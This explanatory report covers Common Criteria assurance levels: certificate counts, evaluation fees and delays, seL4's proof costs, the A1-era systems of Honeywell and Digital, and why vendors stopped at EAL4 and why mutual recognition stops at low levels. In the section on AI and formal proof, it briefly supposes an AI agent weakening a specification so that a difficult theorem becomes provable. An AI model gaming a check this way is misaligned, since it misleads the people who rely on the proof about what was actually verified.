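jtsec's 2019 report states that no product was certified at EAL7 that year, which ANSSI's certificate for ProvenCore contradicts. One missing certificate out of 368 hardly matters for the totals, but at EAL7 it is the difference between none and one. It is safer to read the EAL7 counts as accurate to within a few certificates than as exact.

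Even the totals depend on how certificates are counted. jtsec counted 295 certificates for 2018 in its first report on that year, 355 a year later, and 332 in the historical chart of its 2024 report. Part of the difference comes from certificates that are missing from the central portal but appear on the certification bodies' own websites. These made up 26 of the 382 certificates counted for 2024. The portal also lists some products more than once under different categories, and jtsec's script removes these duplicates.

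A product certified under two levels can appear under both in jtsec's figures, though this probably made little difference in 2024, because the counts for the levels add up to exactly 382. Recertification matters more, because each new certificate for an updated chip counts as a certified product. A company that renews its certificates often can therefore appear to have many more products than it does. The 49 EAL6 certificates in 2024 almost certainly represent fewer than 49 separate designs.

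The level recorded for a product can vary between datasets. For example, sec-certs lists a June 2026 American certificate for Juniper's switch software as EAL1, although the American scheme awards no levels. A count from that list could include EAL1 products that jtsec would count as having no level.

Some evaluations are absent from the public lists. The Dutch certification body's website lists three 2024 certificates only as "withheld", and jtsec left them out. Even if all three were at EAL7, that level's share for the year would be only about 1%. According to ProvenRun's *Security and certifications* page, ProvenCore completed an EAL5+ evaluation on a different type of processor in 2022, but the company never asked ANSSI for a certificate.

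Defence agencies also approve equipment through their own evaluations. Fox-IT, for example, advertises its diode as compliant with NATO's requirements for COSMIC TOP SECRET, the alliance's highest classification. Counts of Common Criteria certificates don't include such approvals, and it is not known how many products governments have examined very thoroughly in private.

The counts also omit failed attempts, such as when a vendor begins an EAL7 evaluation and then abandons it or settles for EAL5.

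Comparisons with later years will be harder because the European schemes that issued nearly all the upper-level certificates have changed. atsec's *One year of EUCC* explains that the EU's national schemes have been barred from issuing new certificates since March 2026, and that the EUCC, the EU's own scheme based on the Common Criteria, has replaced them. jtsec planned to continue its series. Its parent company, Applus+ Laboratories (2025), announced a talk on the 2025 statistics, and a conference in Rome scheduled one on the 2026 statistics for 29 September 2026. The abstract of the Rome talk, ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), raises the question of whether the EUCC has changed the number of certificates or their regional distribution, but contains no counts.

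### Which levels were rare

EAL7 was rarely pursued for any kind of product, if "pursued" means "reached". Even if the count were off by a few certificates, or doubled, EAL7 would still make up less than 1% of the total.

EAL6 certificates were rare until about the middle of the 2010s, but they no longer are for chips and smart cards. EAL5 was never as rare, accounting for 15% of all certificates up to 2018. Both levels appear to be rare among network equipment, printers and general-purpose software. That conclusion is inferred from who received the certificates and under which profiles, because jtsec did not count levels separately for each type of product. It also doesn't apply to recent American products, which had no assurance level to reach.

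## What does a higher level cost?

The laboratory's invoice is only part of what a vendor pays for a certificate. The vendor's engineers have to write the evidence, and for the upper levels they may have to redesign the product to make it possible to analyse. Some customers will not buy until the product is certified, and the vendor has to repeat part of the work whenever the product changes. The published figures mostly cover laboratory fees and waiting times, and the only ones broken down by level are about twenty years old.

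### Fees and waiting times

The clearest prices by level come from Jean Schaffer, the director of NIAP in 2004, who passed on what American laboratories had told NIAP. Yasin (2004), in *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria*, reported Schaffer's figures of $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months at EAL2, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years at EAL4. The low and high ends of both ranges were at least three times higher at EAL4. The level may not explain all of the difference, because Schaffer's examples at EAL2 were firewalls, routers and switches, while the example at EAL4 was operating systems, which are much larger.

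The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also collected data from laboratories. Its report *Information Assurance* (2006) charts the range of costs and times for EAL2, EAL3 and EAL4 evaluations on scales that end at $350,000 and 25 months. GAO's most expensive example therefore cost less than half of Schaffer's upper figure for EAL4. Vendors negotiated the price of each evaluation separately, so the figures may differ because they describe different evaluations.

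Other figures from the period aren't broken down by level. According to studies cited by Jackson (2007) in *The Common Criteria*, a typical evaluation took two years and cost $250,000. Daniel Kent, who ran systems engineering for Cisco's federal sales, said in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) that evaluations commonly took 10 to 18 months and should take no more than six. In the 1990s, vendors reported spending $1 million and even $2.5 million on evaluations comparable to EAL4.

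| Who supplied the figure | Year | Level | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, through NIAP's director (Yasin) | 2004 | EAL2 | $100,000–170,000 | 4–6 months |
| Laboratories, through NIAP's director (Yasin) | 2004 | EAL4 | $300,000–750,000 | 1–2 years |
| Laboratories, through GAO | 2006 | EAL2 to EAL4 | At most $350,000 | At most 25 months |
| Cisco manager (Nextgov) | 2006 | Not given | Not given | 10–18 months |
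| Studies relayed by Jackson | 2007 | "Typical" | $250,000 | 2 years |
| Patel | 2026 | Not given | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Months to years |

The 2026 figure repeats an estimate from earlier research. It suggests that evaluations have not become cheap, but it is too broad to show a trend. American consumer prices have risen by roughly 70% since 2004, so Schaffer's range for EAL4 would be about $500,000 to $1.3 million in today's money. Since the American scheme no longer awards levels, a vendor that wants EAL4 must use another country's scheme, where prices may differ.

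None of these figures covers EAL5, EAL6 or EAL7. American laboratories could hardly have supplied figures for those levels, because the National Security Agency had to test whatever part of an evaluation went beyond EAL4, according to a GAO footnote. The American figures probably also leave out much of the certification body's work. NIAP told GAO that it wanted legislation to let it recover the cost of reviewing evaluations, which suggests that taxpayers were covering it.

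Evaluation costs can also differ widely between products at the same level. GAO found that vendors raised their own costs by including features in the security target that agencies might not need. It also found that a product could cost less to evaluate if a small number of modules performed its security functions, since the laboratory might then not have to examine the rest.

### Evidence, redesign and delay

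Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors took about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could start. This partly explains why vendors and laboratories disagreed about how long evaluations took. Vendors counted from their decision to seek a certificate until they received it, while laboratories counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing.

The six-month figure is an average for American evaluations, which rarely went above EAL4. EAL6 requires more evidence, which presumably takes longer to write. A second evaluation is cheaper if the vendor has kept its documents up to date.

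Poor preparation raises the cost at any level. Patel describes vendors who assemble the interface specification from sales datasheets, which explain what a product is for but not how its interfaces behave. The laboratory sends such documents back, sometimes repeatedly. If the vendor delivers a new build during testing, weeks of results may become worthless. A missing mandatory feature is worse, because the evaluation has to wait until the vendor builds it.

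Redesign is harder to price, but the seL4 microkernel, whose developers planned for proof from the start, gives some idea of what it involves. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that the developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language that is comparatively easy to reason about, and then translated it into C. This took 2.2 person-years in total. A standard estimating tool predicted four for a kernel of that size, so the prototype seems to have saved money.

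The seL4 team gave up some speed to make the kernel provable. The fastest proved version needed 227 processor cycles to pass a short message between programs, while the team's best unproved version needed 188. The kernel's worst-case response to an interrupt, a signal from a device that needs attention, was about ten times slower than seemed achievable. Faster responses would have meant letting interrupts break into more of the kernel's operations, and the team judged most of the extra proofs too hard or too laborious. A vendor with faster competitors would have to count the lost speed among the drawbacks of high assurance.

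Delay costs a vendor sales. If a firewall sells for three years before a new model replaces it, an evaluation that takes 18 months after release uses up half that time. Starting earlier is difficult. Wesley Higaki, who directed product certification at the security company Symantec, told GCN (2007) that the information for the security target often did not exist until late in development. NIAP's director at the time, Audrey Dale, said the agency wanted to evaluate finished products. However, at least one vendor in GAO's study entered evaluation before its product's public release.

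### What seL4's proof cost

No price list covers the upper levels, but seL4 is the best-documented case of the effort formal verification takes, which its team measured in person-years.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the executable specification follows the abstract one | 8 |
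| Proving that the C code follows the executable specification | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Klein and colleagues put the total at $362 per line of code, or a little over $3 million for 8,700 lines. That is about $139,000 per person-year. Much of the money went on research and tools that a second project could reuse. They estimated that a similar new kernel, including its proof, would take eight person-years and cost $127 per line. Proving integrity and confidentiality took another 4.1 person-years, and extending the correctness proof to the machine code took about two.

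Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code for EAL6. Its 2009 paper gave $10,000, which the group later corrected as a typing error. On its *Proof Statistics* page, the group applies the rule to seL4 and gets $8.7 million, for what it considers less assurance than its own proof provides.

The comparison favours seL4 more than it should. The $1,000 figure may come from a single vendor. microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog of seL4's co-designer Gernot Heiser, gives the same figure as an estimate that Green Hills had made about ten years earlier for its own high-assurance microkernel. That estimate covered everything from design through evaluation and certification. The $362 for seL4 excludes the costs of a laboratory, a certification body, and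 evidence about development sites and delivery. Those items would have to cost about $5.5 million to close the gap, which seems a lot for such a small kernel, so seL4 may well have been cheaper, but the figures don't show by how much.

### From ten thousand lines to thirty million

The table shows rough estimates for a kernel of 10,000 lines and an operating system of 30 million, calculated by multiplying these rates by the size of each.

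| Rate per line | 10,000 lines | 30 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| $127 (estimate for repeating seL4's proof) | $1.3 million | $3.8 billion |
| $362 (seL4, including research) | $3.6 million | $10.9 billion |
| $1,000 (rule of thumb for EAL6) | $10 million | $30 billion |

The left-hand column is plausible, since it describes software about the same size as the software the rates came from. The right-hand column assumes that a line costs the same to prove no matter how much other code surrounds it. But Heiser writes that, in the team's experience, proof effort grows roughly with the square of the size. The larger system has 3,000 times as many lines as the smaller one, so it would need nine million times the effort. At seL4's cost, that comes to about $33 trillion, roughly a year's output of the American economy.

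Much of the reason is invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the software does, such as "no two programs own the same page of memory". They took up 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of seL4's proof. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so a system with twice as many of both has four times as many combinations to check.

The square of code size is only a rough guide to proof effort, though, and seL4's history doesn't fit it well. When the team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces, the prototype grew by 37%. The extra proof added 32% to the time already spent, far less than the 88% the square would predict. A later change affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof, because it broke assumptions all over the kernel. Proof effort seems to depend more on how much a piece of code interacts with the rest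 than on its length.

Dividing a system into parts that cannot interfere with one another can also help engineers avoid the $33 trillion cost. They can prove each part separately, so the cost grows more nearly in line with size. They may also be able to leave most parts unproved, because a small verified kernel can confine a large unverified program and keep its faults from damaging the parts on which security depends. Engineers would then not need to prove all 30 million lines, but the certificate could cover only what the proved parts guarantee.

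### When the product changes

When a vendor releases a new version of a certified product, certification bodies use a procedure called assurance continuity to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. The vendor writes an analysis that lists the changes and explains which evidence each one affects. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the existing certificate. If they are major, a laboratory has to evaluate the new version, though it can reuse earlier results that still hold.

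Which route applies depends on how the change affects security, not on its size. On the ministry's data diode, a new power switch would probably be minor. A new optical sensor on the receiving board would probably be major, even if it fitted the same socket, because the claim that data flows only one way depends on the sensor being unable to emit light. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one.

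Customers need security patches sooner than other updates, but a patch that repairs the login code changes a security function, so it may well need a laboratory's attention. If a vendor releases a patch every month and the product's evaluation takes a year, the certified version is twelve patches out of date when the certificate arrives. In GAO's survey, 10 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the versions on the list were not the most current.

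A higher level makes each change more expensive because the vendor has more evidence to revise. At EAL4, a patch may require a new description of one module. At EAL6, the vendor must also update the mapping from code to design and, if the change affects the formal model, repair the proofs. Klein and colleagues recorded how much work such repairs took them.

| Change to seL4 | Effort to make it | Effort to prove it again |
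|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | A day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| New mechanism for replying to messages | Not given | About 1 person-year |

Proving the system call correct took up to a week for one day of programming. A company could accept that for a kernel that rarely changes, but hardly for a product with hundreds of changes a month. The team did avoid one common kind of change, because once it had proved the code correct, there were no more implementation bugs to fix.

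### Whether AI makes proof cheap

People wrote nearly all of seL4's proof by hand, about 200,000 lines by 2009, and that labour accounts for most of the cost. The group first tried to reduce this labour with a new programming language, Cogent, whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the translation is correct. Heiser reports that proving two functions of a file system written in Cogent took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines of code, compared with 1.4 for seL4. He warned against concluding much from the difference because the two functions totalled only 500 lines.

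AI systems have since cut the labour far more in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days. A mathematician held a five-year grant for the same task, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long in the proof language Lean, and that the only human guidance on the mathematics came from one researcher's occasional instructions.

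The agents produced about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Anthropic used an internal model, so there is no list price. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the output would cost $150,000, roughly the cost of one person-year at seL4's rates. The text that the agents had to read would cost extra. Smaller projects need much less. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise a well-known theorem about sums of three primes in three days.

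There is good reason to expect similar savings for software proofs, because they are often long and repetitive, and a proof checker rejects a wrong step no matter who wrote it. But the work on Fermat's Last Theorem didn't measure the cost of proving a kernel correct. Claude had a published human proof to follow, whereas the developers of a new product have to work out why their code is correct, and sometimes find errors in it as they do.

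The mathematicians also knew exactly what they wanted to prove. The theorem fits on one line, and Lean's main library already contained a formal statement of it, so a program could confirm that Claude had proved the right theorem. A firewall vendor has no such statement to check its own against. It might choose to prove that every packet the firewall forwards matches a rule that permits it. But this is also true of a firewall that blocks all traffic and of one whose factory settings permit everything, so the vendor could have a valid proof for a product no customer would want.

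The seL4 team recorded half a person-year for the first versions of the specifications, which state the property to be proved, and 11 person-years for the proofs. The first figure excludes later revisions. The first stage of the proof led the team to make some 300 changes to the abstract specification, about half of them because of faults in the algorithms or the design.

Confidentiality required a deeper revision because the original specification left some of the kernel's behavior open, so an implementation that met it could still have revealed a secret. Specifying that behavior and repairing the existing proofs took 18.5 person-months, nearly as much as the 20.4 spent on the confidentiality proofs themselves.

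AI could speed up these revisions too, since a failed proof would expose a bad specification in hours instead of months. But an agent that can edit the specification can make a difficult theorem provable by weakening it, so a person has to review every change to the theorem's statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

The seL4 team estimated that repeating the project would take about eight person-years. If the proofs took no effort, the kernel and the first specifications would still take roughly 2.7 person-years, or some $375,000 at the team's rates. That is about a third of the team's estimate, and it excludes any later revisions to the specification. The vendor would also have to pay for the laboratory's work.

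## Why did most vendors stop at moderate levels?

Vendors choosing a level around 2000 could already see that some high-assurance systems had sold poorly or been cancelled before the first Common Criteria certificate was issued. In the 1980s several American firms built systems for class A1, the highest class of the Orange Book. Honeywell finished one and sold very few. Digital Equipment spent most of a decade on another and cancelled it before it went on sale. These firms had been willing to pay for high assurance, so cost alone can't explain why most later vendors stopped at moderate levels.

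### What A1 required

The American military wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. In 1972 a panel advising the Air Force estimated that the lack of such machines was costing it $100 million a year, as MacKenzie and Pottinger recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997). Early cost estimates were hopeful. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) thought a properly designed core for a shared system would probably cost no more than 10% extra.

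The basic rules for such a computer are short. Give every program the clearance of the person running it, and every file a classification, both on a scale from unclassified to top secret. Then:

- a program may read a file only if clearance ≥ classification
- a program may write to a file only if classification ≥ clearance

The second rule stops a program from copying a secret into a file that less trusted people can read. These rules are the core of the Bell–LaPadula model, which dominated military computer security for about fifteen years. To earn A1, a developer had to write a formal specification of the system and use a government-approved proof tool to show that the specification was consistent with such a model.

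The proof stopped at the specification. The government had planned a further class, A2, that would have extended it to the source code, but the tools were too slow. On one early project, trained specialists verified between two and six lines of code per working day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed between 7 and 20 years to verify a kernel of 10,000 lines. Fewer than 200 people had the skill to do this work.

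Researchers disagreed about whether it was worth proving a design correct without also verifying the code. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem provers, argued that nobody should trust a verified design until someone had shown that the running program implemented it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that proof would find the most serious flaws in the design rather than the code. He also doubted that anyone could verify a whole system in time, because the vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the end of an evaluation.

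The officials behind the Orange Book expected vendors to start at C2, a modest class, and move up to higher classes. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that they nicknamed B1, the first class with compulsory rules about secrecy, "training wheels" for the classes above it. The table below combines Lipner's yearly counts with his description of the situation in 1990. The counts include repeat evaluations of the same product.

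| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1990 | Evaluations, 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control access to their own files | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | Audit records, and no leftover data in new files | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels and compulsory rules | 4 | 24 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 2 | 4 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 0 | 5 |
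| A1 | Formal proof that the specification fits the model | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 20 | 56 |

Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, including four at A1. Most of the 15 came after 1990, but these were the last of the earlier projects and new versions of existing products. Lipner found no new projects aimed at those classes after the government changed its emphasis to C2 around that time.

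### The systems that earned it

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, SCOMP, was the first, in the mid-1980s. It began as part of an Air Force project to rebuild Multics, a large time-sharing system, around a small security kernel. The Air Force project lost its funding in 1976 and ended, but Honeywell's government contracting arm continued to work on SCOMP. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of Pascal, and another 10,000 lines of trusted C code ran outside it. The specification was too complex for the proof tools to process fully, so the team did much of the analysis by hand.

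Honeywell sold fewer than 30 SCOMP machines and never recovered its costs. When it prepared to move the system to newer hardware, its marketing staff concluded that an A1 rating would attract at most 5% more customers than a B3 rating. If the new version had sold as badly as the old one, that would have meant one or two extra sales to pay for all the formal work. Honeywell dropped the proofs and aimed for B3. STOP, a descendant of SCOMP, later reached EAL5+ under the Common Criteria, and in 2014 Lipner considered it the only one of the high-assurance systems still on sale.

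Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, earned A1 in 1991. Its developer, the System Development Corporation, had learned from earlier failures in which programmers wrote the code while mathematicians wrote the specification. The programmers had finished first, so the mathematicians derived the specification from the finished program. On Blacker, the company taught the programmers the formal notation and had the mathematicians review the code. They still wrote and proved each specification about three times before it was right, and the government's evaluation took five years. The government had ordered Blacker for a network it was already running, so the product didn't have to find a market.

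GEMSOS, a small kernel from Gemini Computers, earned A1 in 1994 as the core of a network processor, but it remained a specialist product. Roger Schell, who had formulated the idea of a security kernel as an Air Force officer in the early 1970s, helped develop it. When the Charles Babbage Institute recorded its *Col. Roger R. Schell (USAF, ret.) Interview* (2012), Schell was president of Aesec, which had taken over GEMSOS.

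A fourth kernel project, LOCK, began as research meant to meet or exceed A1. According to *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001), it turned over seven years into the Standard Mail Guard, a product for checking mail between networks. A mail guard has a much smaller job than a shared computer, and a customer can add one without replacing anything else.

### Digital's security kernel

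Digital Equipment was one of the largest computer makers, and its VAX machines were common in government offices. In 1981 its engineers proposed an A1 system for the VAX, and a study the next year found this feasible. They chose to build a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that lets one computer behave like several separate ones. Each virtual machine could run one of Digital's ordinary operating systems at its own level of secrecy, while the kernel underneath kept them apart. Most secure systems at the time made customers give up the programs they already used, a serious weakness that this design avoided.

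A research prototype was running by 1984. The full kernel took another five years and grew to almost 50,000 executable statements, several times the size of SCOMP's. The engineers built it in layers, a structure that EAL6 now requires, but they never finished the formal top-level specification, which would have been over 12,000 lines long. They also admitted that the proofs and the programming were never as closely connected as they would have liked. Even so, they believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

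Outside customers began full field tests in late 1989, and they went well. Paul Karger and four of the other developers reported in a 1991 retrospective that the kernel was fast enough for the team to do much of its own development on it. Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko still thought the kernel's design worth studying in 2012, more than twenty years after the cancellation (*Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*).

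But the kernel ran on a VAX model near the end of its life, which was slower than Digital's latest machines and more expensive for its speed. To save time, the team had left out Ethernet support, and potential customers complained. The product was also a time-sharing system, built for many users at terminals connected to one computer, and by 1989 many of those users were getting their own workstations. The Orange Book's classes were also written for standalone computers, as Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*.

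In addition to the engineering cost, vendors of higher-class systems faced export controls, which shrank an already small market by limiting the countries they could sell in. The State Department restricted sales of B3 and A1 operating systems so heavily that Digital expected to lose orders even from close NATO allies. C2 systems faced no comparable obstacle.

Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote his explanation that this was a better business decision than "living with an unprofitable offering". Digital had plans for newer hardware and the missing features, but Lipner did not believe sales would ever repay the additional work. But some developers thought there were enough customers.

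Lipner's account is partly a defence of his own decision, and nobody can check what the sales would have been. But it is plausible, because Honeywell had already put a finished A1 product on the market and found almost no buyers. IBM's experience also supports it. In the mid-1980s IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, then gave it to a security consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. B2 required a formal model but no proof about the specification, so demand was already weak one or two classes below the level where the most difficult mathematics began.

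### Lowering the target

The government eventually settled for the lower C2 rating. A 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, and officials promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner thinks the policy worked, since agencies soon found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation.

His counts are less clear-cut. There were 12 C2 evaluations in the seven years to 1990 and 20 in the following eight, a rise from about 1.7 a year to 2.5. B1 evaluations rose much faster although the policy didn't require them, but repeat evaluations exaggerate that increase. The policy does show that vendors would have an ordinary product evaluated when the government insisted on it, but they had no similar reason to go through a harder evaluation.

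Commercial customers gave vendors no reason to go higher either. Banks cared a great deal about security, but they worried more about someone altering a payment than reading it, and they had no clearances for a computer to enforce. The features of C2 mostly met their needs. Even military users found strict secrecy rules awkward. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried them in a message system, the system was almost unusable without exceptions, which weakened the argument that it was secure.

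### INTEGRITY-178B and the separation kernel profile

The Common Criteria removed one obstacle to high assurance by letting developers claim a high level for a small, simple function. The Orange Book had tied assurance to features, so a developer aiming for A1 had to build a whole multilevel system. European critics thought this was partly why even design proofs were so difficult.

A separation kernel fits this description well. It divides a computer into partitions and lets information pass between them only along routes its owner has listed. In 2007 the US government published a protection profile for such kernels, intended for systems that hold very valuable data and face highly capable attackers. The profile's assurance requirements were roughly those of EAL6, with additions.

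Green Hills Software already sold a suitable product, INTEGRITY-178B, which ran in military aircraft. The company had put it through the strictest level of aviation software certification, so it already had a small, stable kernel and extensive evidence about it. The aircraft electronics company Rockwell Collins modelled the kernel in ACL2, a theorem prover, and proved that the model allowed only authorised flows between partitions. Reviewers compared the model with the C code by hand. NSA staff ran their own penetration tests, and in September 2008 the American scheme certified the kernel at EAL6+ on one particular circuit board with an embedded PowerPC processor.

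Green Hills set up a subsidiary to sell the technology outside aviation and defence. No rival obtained a certificate at the same level, although Wind River had a competing kernel, VxWorks MILS, under evaluation in 2009, and LynuxWorks advertised LynxSecure as designed for EAL7.

In 2011 the NSA withdrew the profile and stopped certifying kernels against it. The agency explained that meeting the profile alone did not give enough confidence that classified information would be safe in the larger system around the kernel. An aircraft computer or a secure workstation also has device drivers, firmware, applications and a configuration chosen by whoever assembled it. Even a perfect kernel can allow an unsafe flow of information if the configuration permits it.

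The profile had lasted about four years. A company that began designing a kernel for it in 2008 could easily have lost its chance at a certificate before its evaluation ended. The American scheme was also abandoning assurance levels during this period, so the company would have had to take its evidence abroad. By 2014 the scheme had concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and it replaced them with tests of specific features.

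IBM researchers, again including Karger, designed a smart card operating system called Caernarvon for evaluation at EAL7, but it never received a certificate.

### Testing the explanations against the cases

Weak demand is the best-supported explanation. Honeywell had a finished product with the highest rating but sold fewer than 30. IBM gave its product away. When the American government made evaluation compulsory for national security systems in 2002, vendors could comply at a moderate level, and other countries did not have to recognise most certificates above EAL4. By contrast, buyers of smart card chips ask for high levels, and chip makers routinely supply them.

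The armed forces complained of losing $100 million a year but bought few of the machines meant to prevent the loss, and buyers' lack of interest doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the savings would have been spread over the whole Air Force, while each office paid for its own computer. An office manager with a fixed budget would have been choosing between an old, expensive machine and a new, cheap one. MacKenzie and Pottinger don't test this explanation directly.

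Waivers better explain why vendors started such projects and then regretted them. One participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the government kept publishing requests for proposals with strong security requirements, which it later waived or weakened. Digital would probably not have spent eight years on A1 if the government had never mentioned it. Mary Ann Davidson of Oracle described the same habit of granting waivers before 2002. With the separation kernel profile, the government dropped the requirement altogether, but there too vendors had to rely on the requirement for longer than the government maintained it.

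The usual complaint about certification is that it takes longer than the product stays current. Blacker's five-year evaluation supports this, but Digital's kernel does so only in part, because the delay came from building something that could pass. Digital spent eight years on design and development, and the project ended before the kernel received a rating, so even an instant evaluation would have saved little time.

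Delay also reduced demand, so the two explanations overlap. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which high assurance made products late and expensive, buyers chose newer and cheaper ones, and low sales pushed the price up further. If a system costs $30 million to develop, each buyer's share is $1 million with 30 buyers but $10,000 with 3,000, and a vendor cannot attract the extra buyers by improving its proofs.

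Size is a convincing explanation for why Windows and Red Hat Linux stopped at moderate levels. Digital's team could not finish a formal specification for 50,000 statements, and commercial operating systems have tens of millions of lines. Size explains much less about small kernels, since GEMSOS, INTEGRITY-178B and ProvenCore, a French operating system at EAL7, all reached the highest level or came close. The Common Criteria let developers of small products claim high levels without adding unnecessary features, but very few did so outside chips and data diodes. If size had been the main obstacle, far more small products should have reached those levels.

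Buyers may also have been unable to judge what they were getting. If customers can't distinguish a secure product from an insecure one, they won't pay extra for security, and vendors stop providing it. Economists call this a market for lemons. A certificate is supposed to solve this problem, and the Orange Book's designers deliberately combined features and assurance into a single class so that an ordinary programme manager could use it without understanding the details. Yet SCOMP had the highest possible rating and still failed to sell. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation under the Common Criteria, where a buyer has to read the security target to learn what an EAL4+ covers. But it can't explain the end of the separation kernel profile, since the NSA was as well informed as any buyer.

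The need for government evaluators probably mattered least. In the United States, the NSA had to do the work above EAL4 itself, and its limited staff could have produced a queue. This gave vendors another reason to stop at EAL4. However, American companies were free to use licensed laboratories in Europe that could evaluate at the upper levels, and chip makers did so. The large software vendors also obtained certificates abroad, but they generally stayed at EAL4.

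Several of these explanations predict the same result, so a count of certificates cannot choose between them. Other evidence might.

| Explanations that are hard to tell apart | What both predict | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers never required high assurance; government waived the requirement | Few sales of finished products | Whether the requirement appears in the request for proposals and is missing from the final contract |
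| Building and certifying took too long; products were too large | Big, changing products stop at EAL4, while small, stable ones go higher | The level chosen for small products that change every few months |
| Buyers saw little value; buyers could not judge the value | No higher price for a higher level | Whether expert buyers pay more than ordinary ones |
| Too few government evaluators; too little demand | Few American certificates above EAL4 | Whether vendors were waiting in a queue, and what they chose abroad |

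The existing cases provide some evidence on two of these rows. The participant's account of diluted requirements favours waivers as the explanation for the A1 period, and the behaviour of American software vendors in Europe favours weak demand over a shortage of evaluators. Time and size are harder to separate, because small products usually change slowly as well. If AI cuts the time and cost of formal work to a fraction, and vendors of small kernels still stop at EAL4, then neither time nor cost was the main obstacle.

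### Whether stopping at EAL4 was reasonable

Many vendors would say that stopping at moderate levels was reasonable because their customers valued the extra evidence less than the features and speed they would have had to give up for it. Digital's customers, for example, missed Ethernet support, but no one reported that they asked for the unfinished part of the formal specification.

Stopping at a moderate level can be reasonable for buyers too. Suppose a ministry expects ten serious breaches in a decade, two through flaws in the operating system and the rest through stolen passwords, careless staff, badly configured networks and faulty applications. If a higher level prevented half of the operating system breaches, it would prevent one breach of the ten. Spending the same money on better passwords and training might prevent three or four. These figures are invented, but the NSA withdrew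 the separation kernel profile for a similar reason, which was that the security of one component was too weak a guide to the security of the whole system.

The argument is weaker for components that everything else depends on. If an attacker who controls the kernel can also bypass the passwords, the network rules and the applications, a kernel flaw does more damage than its share of past breaches suggests. The argument is also weaker when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, which has the resources to look for the one flaw that remains. The government had originally wanted A1 for these situations.

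A choice of assurance level can also suit the vendor and the buyer while harming someone else. If a hospital buys a cheaper system and thieves steal its patients' records, the patients bear part of the loss. The hospital and the vendor have little reason to consider that part when they settle on a level, so EAL4 may not have been enough even though both were content with it.

For an existing product, EAL4 was probably the sensible place to stop, as the standard's guidance suggests. Going further would have meant redesigning software whose customers were mostly satisfied. A company starting a new kernel could aim higher, but only if it expected someone to buy the result. Blacker and Digital's kernel were under development at the same time for the same evaluation class, and both projects had similar trouble keeping their proofs consistent with the code. Blacker's developers, who had a customer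 committed to using their work, finished it.

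## Why does mutual recognition stop at the lower levels?

Governments have agreed to accept each other's certificates only up to a certain level, so a vendor that pays for a higher level may not have it recognized abroad. The CCRA covered EAL1 to EAL4 in 2000, but since 2014 it has covered only EAL1 and EAL2 for most products.

### What recognition is worth to a vendor

Below the ceiling for mutual recognition, a firewall maker that sells to ten governments can pay for one evaluation instead of ten. Cisco considers this one of the standard's main benefits.

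Above the ceiling, the vendor has to persuade each additional government separately to accept the evaluation. Suppose a laboratory charges $200,000 for the part of an evaluation below the ceiling and another $200,000 for the part above it. If ten governments want the higher level and none accepts another's work above the ceiling, the vendor pays for the lower part once and the upper part ten times, or $2.2 million. With recognition at every level, it would pay $400,000. This hypothetical case is extreme, because a government can accept foreign work without having promised to, and a second laboratory can often reuse the first one's results. But the vendor can't count on either when it chooses a level.

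### How the ceiling fell

Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first agreement in October 1998, according to Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998). By May 2000 it had thirteen members, who that month adopted CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000). Article 2 limits recognition to the requirements of "Evaluation Assurance Levels 1 through 4". Members could extend it to higher levels later only if they all agreed.

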